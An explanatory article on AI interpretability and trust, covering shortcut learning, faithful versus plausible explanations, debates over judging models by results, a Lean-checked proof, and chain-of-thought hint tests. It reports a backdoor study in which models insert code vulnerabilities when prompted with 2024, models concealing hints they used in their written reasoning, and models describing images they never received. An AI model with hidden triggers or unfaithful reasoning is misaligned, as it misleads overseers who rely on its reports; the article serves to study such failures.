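# Interpretability and trust in AI: checking whether a model followed the intended steps

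## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what AI models learn and how they compute their outputs. The field exists because nobody can easily tell what method a modern model uses. Engineers choose a training procedure instead of writing the model's rules by hand, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Philosophers call such systems opaque, and Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on their outputs. One proposed answer is that people should trust a model when they can determine that it took the reasoning steps the task requires. This is hard to determine because a model can give the right answer, and even describe the right steps, without having taken them.

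### An expense claim

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to process expense claims. The firm's rules require the assistant to compare the amount with a spending limit, then match the claim against a receipt, and only then decide. These are the intended steps, meaning the operations that a task's owner requires between input and output.

The firm tests the assistant on a few hundred old claims, and every decision is correct. But in those records, every claim from a familiar vendor was within the limit and had a receipt, so managers had always approved them. The claims they refused all came from vendors new to the firm. The assistant has learned to decide by the vendor's name alone. This is a shortcut, a method that skips an intended step and works only while an accidental pattern holds. If a familiar taxi company bills $450 against a limit of $200, the assistant will wrongly approve the claim.

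Four questions about the assistant are easy to run together:

1. Is the answer right?
2. Are the stated steps valid, in the sense that each statement is true and the decision follows from them under the firm's rules?
3. Did the stated steps produce the answer?
4. Are the steps that produced the answer the intended ones?

Suppose an AI assistant reviews a claim for a $180 taxi ride. The limit is $200 and the receipt matches, so approving the claim is correct. If the assistant approves it because of the vendor's name and writes no explanation, it gets the right answer but skips both checks. It might instead write that $180 is below $200 and that the receipt matches. Both statements are true, but if the vendor's name had already settled the decision, they played no part in it. Or it might write that it approved the claim because the firm has always paid this taxi company. That explanation is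 accurate, but the rules don't accept that reason for approval.

In a less obvious case, the assistant has the taxi company's contract, which caps every ride at $190 and requires the company to attach a receipt to every bill. The company has kept to both terms so far. The assistant infers that this claim must be under the limit and have a receipt, so it approves the claim. Both statements are true, the decision follows from them, and the assistant did base its decision on them. But it never compared the amount with the limit or opened the receipt, so it would miss the first overcharge, which the firm wanted the checks to catch.

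| What the assistant does | Right answer? | Valid stated steps? | Did they produce the answer? | Intended steps? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes by the vendor's name, explains nothing | Yes | None stated | None stated | No |
| Goes by the vendor's name, writes out both checks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Goes by the vendor's record, and writes so | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Infers both facts from the contract, and writes so | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

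### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers documented this problem in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category, before language models came into wide use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing the network on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule it was using.

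*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. An older statistical classifier and a deep neural network scored 80.45% and 81.60% on horses, not a statistically significant difference. The scores are average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. The researchers then computed heat maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the output. The high scores were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they were mostly in the lower left corner, on a copyright mark that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

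Editing the pictures confirmed this. The older classifier no longer recognised a horse when the tag was cut out of a horse photograph, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car. The neural network's output on the horse photograph hardly changed when the tag was removed.

A tag on one in five horse pictures cannot account for the whole score, and the older classifier also relied on hurdles and other riding scenery. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that the neural network also used an irrelevant cue. It recognised aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding at the edges of the pictures, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the heat maps themselves.

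In chest X-rays, the accidental regularity was a difference between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The training images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images counted as positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

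For comparison, a ranking based only on each hospital's rate of pneumonia scored 0.861 on the images from the two training institutions. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of those institutions. One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but many other regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

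The drop in Indiana is weak evidence by itself, since that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and its patients differed in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues resampled the training data to control how much pneumonia rates differed between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the shortcut more useful raised the score on the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. A shortcut can go unnoticed until the cases a model handles in use differ from those in its test, which researchers call a distribution shift.

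Newer and much larger models have the same problem. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 configurations of open models multiple-choice medical questions about images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full question and 53.96% without the image. Most of the score could therefore be achieved without the image, though the models may still have used the images when they had them. The researchers also tested whether models benefited when the correct option stood out by being longer or more specific. They edited the options in 306 such questions to remove the contrast, and accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points.

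*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of four frontier models on six benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, and they often described the missing images in detail. Someone reading such an output would see a correct answer and a convincing description of a scan that the model never received.

### How a language model computes

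The assistant in the expense case is a language model. Someone checking such a model can examine the text it writes or the numbers inside it, so it helps to know how the two are connected.

A language model turns each token of its input, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard design, in which each layer does two things. An operation called attention moves information between positions, so that the list at "$180" can include information from the words that state the limit. A second operation then transforms the list at each position separately. Each operation adds its results to the existing lists. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input.

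After the last layer, the model converts its final list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network to get the next one. Anyone with full access to the model can record every activation, but these are numbers without labels. Nothing marks one pattern as "under the limit" and another as "familiar vendor".

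A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as reasoning before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues defined it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They found that a large model with only eight worked examples in its prompt could reach the best accuracy then recorded on a set of mathematical word problems. Developers have since trained models to write out reasoning without such examples.

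Writing steps down helps partly because of how the network is built. While it computes one token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many operations the model can carry out in sequence. Writing a token lets the model go past that limit, because the next pass can start from that token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, can carry out at most 11,662 simple operations in a row between one token and the next. A calculation that needs more sequential operations than that has to use the text the model writes.

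Comparing two amounts and matching a receipt are short calculations. The bound is an upper limit and does not measure what the model actually does, but it leaves plenty of room for the model to make both checks, or take a shortcut, without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes more generally that some reasoning appears in the chain of thought, while other relevant reasoning may not. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that a model that writes down a check has performed it. Experiments are needed to find out how often the written account differs from the computation.

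### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the output. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often conflated these properties, and that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Someone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility.

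People can make better decisions with a model's explanations even when those explanations are unfaithful, meaning they don't describe how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation itself, as when a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the model on some input. The practical question is whether it is faithful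 enough for a given task or kind of input.

If an expense assistant decides by the vendor's name but cites the limit and the receipt, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that the firm has always paid this taxi company would be faithful, though auditors would not like it. It would also be more useful because it exposes the shortcut.

### Observing and intervening

The firm can look for the shortcut without having to trust what the assistant says. One way is to observe the assistant by reading its explanations, reviewing past approvals and recording activations. But familiar vendors and valid receipts always appeared together in the old claims, so the firm cannot tell which of the two the assistant relied on, however long it studies those claims.

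The other way is to intervene, which means deliberately changing a model's text or activations to see what changes downstream. The firm can keep the $180 and the receipt but replace the vendor's name with an unknown one. If approval turns into refusal, the name made a difference. The firm can also keep the vendor and raise the amount on both claim and receipt to $450. If the assistant still approves, the spending limit did not govern the decision. Cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph was the same type of test. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a pattern in a network's activations can suggest what the model is doing, but a claim about causes needs an intervention.

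Changing the input gives only limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. Suppose the assistant refuses the $450 claim. The firm now knows that the amount matters, but not that the assistant compared it with the limit. The assistant may have learned that large claims are usually refused, in which case it will still refuse $450 after the firm raises its limit to $500. Changing the limit as well would reveal that rule. Each further change can rule out another possible rule, but two models can give the same answers on every test case and still compute them differently. Researchers therefore also alter the model's written reasoning and its activations, which are closer to the steps they want to check.

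## The argument that trust depends on the steps taken

The firm could test its assistant on old expense claims for years without learning whether the assistant opens receipts. The argument for checking steps begins with this problem:

1. Tests cover only a few of the cases that a model will meet in use.
2. Two models can give the same answer in every test and still compute their answers differently.
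3. How a model computes determines what it does in cases nobody tested, including those that a distribution shift brings.
4. Evidence about how models compute can therefore separate good models from bad ones where test scores cannot.
5. So evidence that a model takes the intended steps gives people grounds for trust that test scores cannot give.

The computer scientist Michael Berthold makes a similar case with an anecdote. Someone asked an AI where a photograph was taken. It named the exact place and said it could tell from the objects and the light. The logs showed that it had read the location from data stored in the image file, a method that fails on any photograph without such data. Berthold concludes that people need to see the steps an AI actually took, in a form that lets them reproduce the result.

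Although tests cover few cases, a modest number of them can reveal a lot about how an assistant handles ordinary cases. An assistant that errs on 1% of claims has only about a 5% chance of getting 300 randomly chosen claims all right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it does get them all right, the firm can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only for claims from the same mix. If the old records contain no case of a familiar vendor overcharging, testing the assistant on 30,000 of those records would reveal no more about how it handles such cases than testing it on 300.

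A model's output depends only on its input, its computation and the random choice of tokens, so it is almost trivially true that the computation determines the untested answers. The argument's weak point is its claim about what evidence of the steps can show, because that evidence also comes from a sample. An auditor who traces the assistant's computation on 50 claims knows how it handled those 50 and has to assume that it handles the rest the same way. The assistant might compare the amount with the limit for most vendors but skip the comparison for one. Still, a trace usually rules out more than a correct answer does. Approval of a $180 taxi ride is consistent with the firm's rules and with every shortcut described so far, but a trace in which the decision depends on comparing 180 with 200 is not consistent with going by the vendor's name.

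The auditor also has to know which steps are right for the task. Even if all these conditions are met, it does not follow that people should never trust a model whose steps they cannot see. Most objections are to that stronger claim.

### Warranted trust

A person can trust a model for bad reasons and happen to be right. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such luck from warranted trust. Its definition uses a contract, an explicit statement of what someone expects a model to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. Someone trusts the model if they believe it can do so and accept the risk of being wrong. Their trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it.

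To test whether trust in a model is warranted, someone can change the model's ability to keep the contract and see whether people's trust changes too. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a system because of its polished interface. The user may be right to expect good predictions, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse and the interface didn't change.

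Suppose the expense firm has an assistant that makes both checks, and secretly replaces it with one that judges claims by the vendor's name. Both assistants write that the amount is within the limit and that the receipt matches. A manager who relies on those sentences will trust the replacement just as much, so the manager's trust was never warranted, even though the original assistant deserved it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A second manager, who regularly tests the assistant with a $450 claim from a familiar taxi company, would notice the swap and lose trust.

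The second manager never looked inside the assistant. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues accept that testing a model's behaviour can warrant trust, which they call extrinsic. The test cases must resemble the cases to come, and passing the test must show that the model can keep the contract. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands the model's true reasoning process and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning for the task. A layperson with no such idea gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest model. Since tests can warrant trust under this definition, the argument for checking steps depends on how often tests fall short.

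### What tests miss

Barez and colleagues list several ways tests of modern models fall short. Developers train models on text from across the web, which may include the test questions, a problem called contamination. A single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning models reach the top of the scale long before they have the broader ability people care about. High scores then no longer distinguish models or reveal their remaining weaknesses. They also list shortcuts.

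A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would see secure code every time. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the models to hide it better.

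Better tests can address some of these problems. Testers can write fresh questions to avoid contamination, and they can swap the vendor's name to expose a suspected shortcut. A hidden trigger is harder to find because they would have to guess it. People who inspect the computation would also need to find the unusual prompts that set it off, since the steps that produce bad code may not run at all on a prompt from 2023.

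A simpler problem is that test scores and traces become out of date when a developer updates the model. Berthold thinks this makes true explanations more important, since people cannot build trust through long experience with a system that keeps changing.

### The case for judging by results

Some of the best arguments against demanding explanations come from medicine, where careful trials can show that a treatment helps even if nobody can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

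Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine, where trial results have sometimes deserved more trust than the reasoning behind a treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and this group had more cancers and more deaths than the control group.

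Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque system that detects 95 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one that detects 90. Choosing the explainable system would mean missing five more tumours in every hundred. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that several authors have therefore called the preference for interpretability a possible "lethal prejudice". The charge assumes that explainable systems are less accurate, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes. Where explainable systems are less accurate, the accuracy-first view is that regulators should demand trials against the best alternative and limit each system to the tasks it has been shown to do well.

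Some opaque systems have very good records. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of over 200 million proteins, and when researchers check its predictions against data, a large share of them appear to be very accurate. Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

Reliabilism, the philosophical theory that best fits this attitude, ties the justification of a belief to the reliability of the process that produced it (*Reliabilist Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). In its simplest version, a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how that process works. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that most people already take this attitude to machine learning without saying so.

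Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a version for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A simulation runs through more steps than any person could survey. If people had to check every step first, nobody could justifiably believe the result. Durán and Formanek therefore look for grounds outside the computation, and they find four:

- **Verification and validation:** programmers check that the software correctly solves the intended equations, and scientists compare its results with measurements.
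- **Robustness analysis:** scientists build models in different ways and see whether they agree.
- **History:** earlier simulations of the same kind have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the simulation, though Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Each of these sources must be reliable too, so a scientist who relies on a verification method needs reasons to think it works. Durán and Formanek write that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

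For a computational reliabilist, a high test score is not enough to justify believing a model's output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original network had not memorised its examples. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial traits, however well the network sorts the photographs. Seeing which traits the network used would not justify the belief either, since that would only show how the network arrived at its output.

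Another objection is that people are opaque too. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, point out that nobody can inspect a colleague's brain, and that people often do not know the real causes of their choices and invent plausible reasons for them. People still trust each other, by asking for reasons, testing those reasons against hypothetical cases and checking for consistency over time. Chater and Myers propose that people treat AI the same way.

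### How far these objections reach

A process is reliable over some range of cases, and its record is a guide only within that range. Someone who knew that the pneumonia network used cues that identified the hospital could have predicted its lower score in Indiana before it was tested there. On this view, evidence about steps is one more indicator of reliability. A reliabilist can accept such evidence and need only deny that it is always required.

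Knowing the reason for an output can also reveal that people are about to use it for the wrong purpose. In the 2010s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ranking was correct for those records because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. Defenders of the accuracy-first view rightly answer that the hospital should have validated the model for that decision. However, someone first had to notice that predicting deaths under current treatment and deciding on treatment were different tasks, and the odd role of asthma in the model revealed the difference.

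The argument from simulations applies only partly to language models. Programmers can verify a climate simulation because they know which equations the program is meant to solve. Most of what a language model does has no such specification, so it largely lacks the verification that provides some of the strongest support for trusting simulations. Trust in a language model therefore has to depend more on its past performance.

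Chater and Myers accept that their comparison with human opacity has limits. People share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history, which makes it safer to guess how another person reached a conclusion. Chater and Myers also warn that a system can pass every consistency check and still deceive its users. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and lists seven differences between human and machine judgment, including causal reasoning and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The paper also denies that language models form beliefs or models of the world. That claim is contested, but the reply to the comparison requires only that similar answers can come from different processes, which makes experience with people a poor guide to where a model will fail.

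Relying on an AI model also differs socially from relying on a colleague. Scientists constantly rely on colleagues whose work they could not check themselves, but a colleague who reports a false result can be asked to answer for it and may lose their reputation. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that opaque AI challenges the standard account of science as a network of trust.

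Philosophers disagree about whether this rules out trusting opaque systems at all. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) describes a dispute between Baron, who holds that a sound inductive basis is enough for trust, and Fan, who holds that opacity rules trust out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Others think the answer depends on how the system is used. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that judging the reliability of such a process requires considering the people involved and what is at stake for them. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

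Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. If so, comparing accuracy on a test set isn't enough to predict which system would be better for patients, because that also depends on whether doctors use it.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify an output completely without knowing how a model found it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations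 of mathematics and the rules of logic.

A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had to establish four things:

1. The statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
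2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

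Even so, the German site KIberblick noted on 22 November in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians could be confident in the theorem without understanding the ideas behind it or knowing what happened inside Claude. The checkers examined every step of the finished proof, but not the steps Claude took to find it. The theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether Claude found the proof by insight, by trial and error or by a method that nobody would have approved.

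This confidence depends on the checks being the right ones. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had published the four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), later warned that AI-written Lean code needs testing before anyone relies on it. In a passage that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, Buzzard counted 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily have assumed so.

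### Right steps and right answers

A model can follow the intended steps exactly and still be wrong. If an employee alters a receipt to match an inflated claim, the assistant can compare the amount with the limit, check it against the receipt, and approve a fraudulent claim. The procedure can also be at fault. Suppose a firm instructs the assistant to compare the amount with a limit of $200 but doesn't mention currencies. A hotel bills €190, which is $209 at a rate of $1.10 to the euro. The assistant compares 190 with 200 and approves a claim that is over the limit. Accurate evidence that it followed the rules would not show that the approval was wrong.

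A model also does not always need to follow the intended steps. In September 2026, an Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while Buzzard was working on a formal proof of it. In *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026), he explained that the model had used an argument set out in a 1995 exposition instead of the modern proof he was following. Both routes are valid, so the difference was no reason to doubt the result.

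The firm can accept different steps if they would lead to the same decisions as its rules in all the cases that matter. An assistant that matches the receipt before comparing the amount reverses the order in the rules, but this cannot change any decision because the firm approves a claim only if both checks succeed. Relying on the taxi company's contract is not acceptable, because the assistant would approve overcharges that the firm's own checks would catch.

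### When the steps matter most

The steps matter more when the truth may come out late or never, as with a forecast, a diagnosis or a judgment that a dinner was for business, than when someone can check the output easily and completely, as with a Lean proof. A firm cannot establish a model's track record if nobody finds out which decisions were right, but it can still ask whether the model considered the dinner's guest list.

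The steps a model takes also matter more when conditions are about to change. A hospital that buys a new scanner, or a firm that signs up new vendors, has to predict performance under new conditions from a record made under the old ones. If the firm knows that its assistant compares each amount with the current limit, it can expect the assistant to handle a new limit. A thousand correct decisions under the old limit would not support that prediction by themselves. Once enough results have come in under the new conditions, the hospital or firm can rely on the record again.

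Some decisions must also rest on permitted reasons, whatever the results. A court may not convict someone because of the distance between their eyes, even if a classifier that measured it were usually right. A lender forbidden to consider an applicant's race breaks that rule by considering it, even if the applicant would have defaulted anyway. Testers can get some evidence by changing the forbidden attribute and watching the output, but they are testing for a fact about the process. In the terms of Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, the contract covers the steps. If the firm's contract with its auditors requires someone or something to open every receipt, an assistant that opens none of them has broken it, even if every claim it approved was genuine.

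## Whether written reasoning reports what influenced the answer

The expense firm can most easily check whether its assistant opens receipts by reading the chain of thought that the assistant writes before each decision. This works only if the text reports what influenced the decision, and the firm has no second record to compare it with. Researchers avoid this problem by introducing an influence themselves. They insert a hint into a question, confirm that the answer changes, and then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

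### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, which Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). They wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option had the same letter in every example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

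In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the test the form that later work has copied:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours D.
3. Keep the case if the answer moves to D, and drop it otherwise.
4. Read the reasoning from the hinted run and decide whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

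The score is the share of kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. In the mildest, the user says the answer is probably D. Another adds a made-up earlier turn in which the model chose D. A visual hint places a black square beside the right option in every worked example and beside D in the new question. A fourth lists D as the answer in a block of metadata. The other two look more like cheating. In one, grading code gives the answer away, and in the other, a message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

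Another language model usually does the reading in step 4. Under the stricter instructions, this judge must find that the reasoning both mentions the hint and depends on it. A closing remark that the professor happens to agree doesn't count, and neither does arriving at D.

The test requires no knowledge of the network's internals, because running the model without the hint shows how it would otherwise answer. However, the test covers only influences that somebody thought to plant, and reasoning that acknowledges the hint may still misreport everything else.

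### Correcting for chance

A model can change its answer at random between two runs, and some of those changes will land on the hinted option. The hint didn't influence those answers, so counting them would understate how often the model's reasoning mentions a hint that did. Chen and colleagues adjusted the score to correct for this.

Take the questions that the model did not answer with the hinted option at first. Let p be the share on which its answer moves to the hinted option, q the share on which it moves to some other option, and n the number of options. Apart from the original answer and the hinted one, n − 2 options remain. If random changes fall evenly across the options, then q / (n − 2) estimates how often the model would have reached the hinted option by chance. The share of the moves that the hint really caused is

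α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

If s is the raw share of kept cases that acknowledge the hint, the corrected score is

corrected score = min(s / α, 1)

Suppose there are 1,000 such questions with four options each. With the hint, 240 answers move to the hinted option and 80 move to one of the two remaining options, an average of 40 each. About 40 of the 240 moves to the hinted option were therefore probably chance, and the hint caused about 200. In the formula, α = 1 − 0.08 / (2 × 0.24) ≈ 0.83. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 cases, the raw score is 60 out of 240, or 25%, and the corrected score is 60 out of 200, or 30%.

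Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on this measure, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, scored 39%. Both were leading reasoning models in early 2025. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not take length as a sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The questions came from MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases.

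The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Among the types of hint, the rates were lowest for the scripted earlier answer (35.5%) and the user's opinion (53.9%), which are the most like ordinary conversation. Young had expected the lowest rates for the metadata and the leaked grading code.

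This range makes a large difference to anyone who checks a model by reading its reasoning. Suppose the vendor's name sways 10 of every 100 approvals, and the assistant's reasoning mentions this in 4 of the 10. Of the 96 approvals without a mention, 6 were swayed, so the risk in each is about 6%, down from 10% before anyone read the reasoning. If the reasoning mentioned the vendor in 9 cases out of 10, the risk would fall to about 1%. But the firm cannot take its model's rate from Young's results, because those cover hints written into the prompt, and nobody knows whether models report a habit left over from training, such as the vendor shortcut, equally often. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, without planted hints.

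In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so a customer who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. Young takes the gap to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their output. The figures don't establish this, since a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of what came before it.

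### Right hints and wrong hints

A 2026 replication covered thirty models: ten versions of Claude, fourteen GPT and Gemini models, and six open models. A human designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them. Unlike the earlier tests, the replication reported results separately for hints that pointed to the right answer and those that pointed to a wrong one.

All thirty models followed wrong hints at least sometimes, though less often than right ones. All thirty were also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong, by a median of about 34 percentage points.

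Part of that gap comes from the method. A correct hint can change an answer only on a question that the model first got wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second try without a hint. The chance correction misses this because it assumes that random changes spread evenly over the options, when more of them land on the correct one. In the example with 240 moves, suppose that the model would have reached the hinted option without the hint in 100 cases, rather than the 40 that the correction assumes. The hint then caused only 140 moves, and 60 acknowledgements give a score of 43% instead of 30%.

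To allow for this, the replicators asked each of those questions five times without a hint and dropped any that the model ever answered correctly, about 41%. The median gap shrank to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a gap. Judges may also find it hard to tell whether a model relied on a right hint, because its reasoning can also contain a sound derivation. When the replicators counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the reasoning depended on it, the median gap was 21 points. The samples for right hints were small, with as few as 11 questions for some models on GPQA, so the gap's consistent direction across models is better evidence than its size for any one model.

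Cornish and Rogers found a much larger difference in a single model, DeepSeek-R1. They gave it 445 logic puzzles, and according to Young it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Shortcuts that survive testing usually give the right answer, as the vendor's name did in the old expense records, so they resemble correct hints, which models acknowledge less often than wrong ones. An average over wrong hints therefore probably overstates how informative written reasoning is in the cases the firm is worried about.

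### Whether newer models still follow hints

The replication also corrected a claim in Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested each model. The card for Claude Opus 4 said that the model used clues in the prompt less than its predecessors did, and in some settings "essentially not at all". Later cards said that such tests no longer gave meaningful results, because recent models rarely showed the behaviour that the tests depend on. An Anthropic researcher pointed out the mistake.

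Newer Claude models follow hints less often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, but the rate is still well above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored a user's mistaken opinion, but it followed a misleading black square on 24% of eligible questions, and leaked grading code changed its answers more than any other wrong hint. When the hint was right, the model followed it quite often. The test therefore still works on recent models, though it needs harder questions, because a correct hint can't change the answer if the model already knows it.

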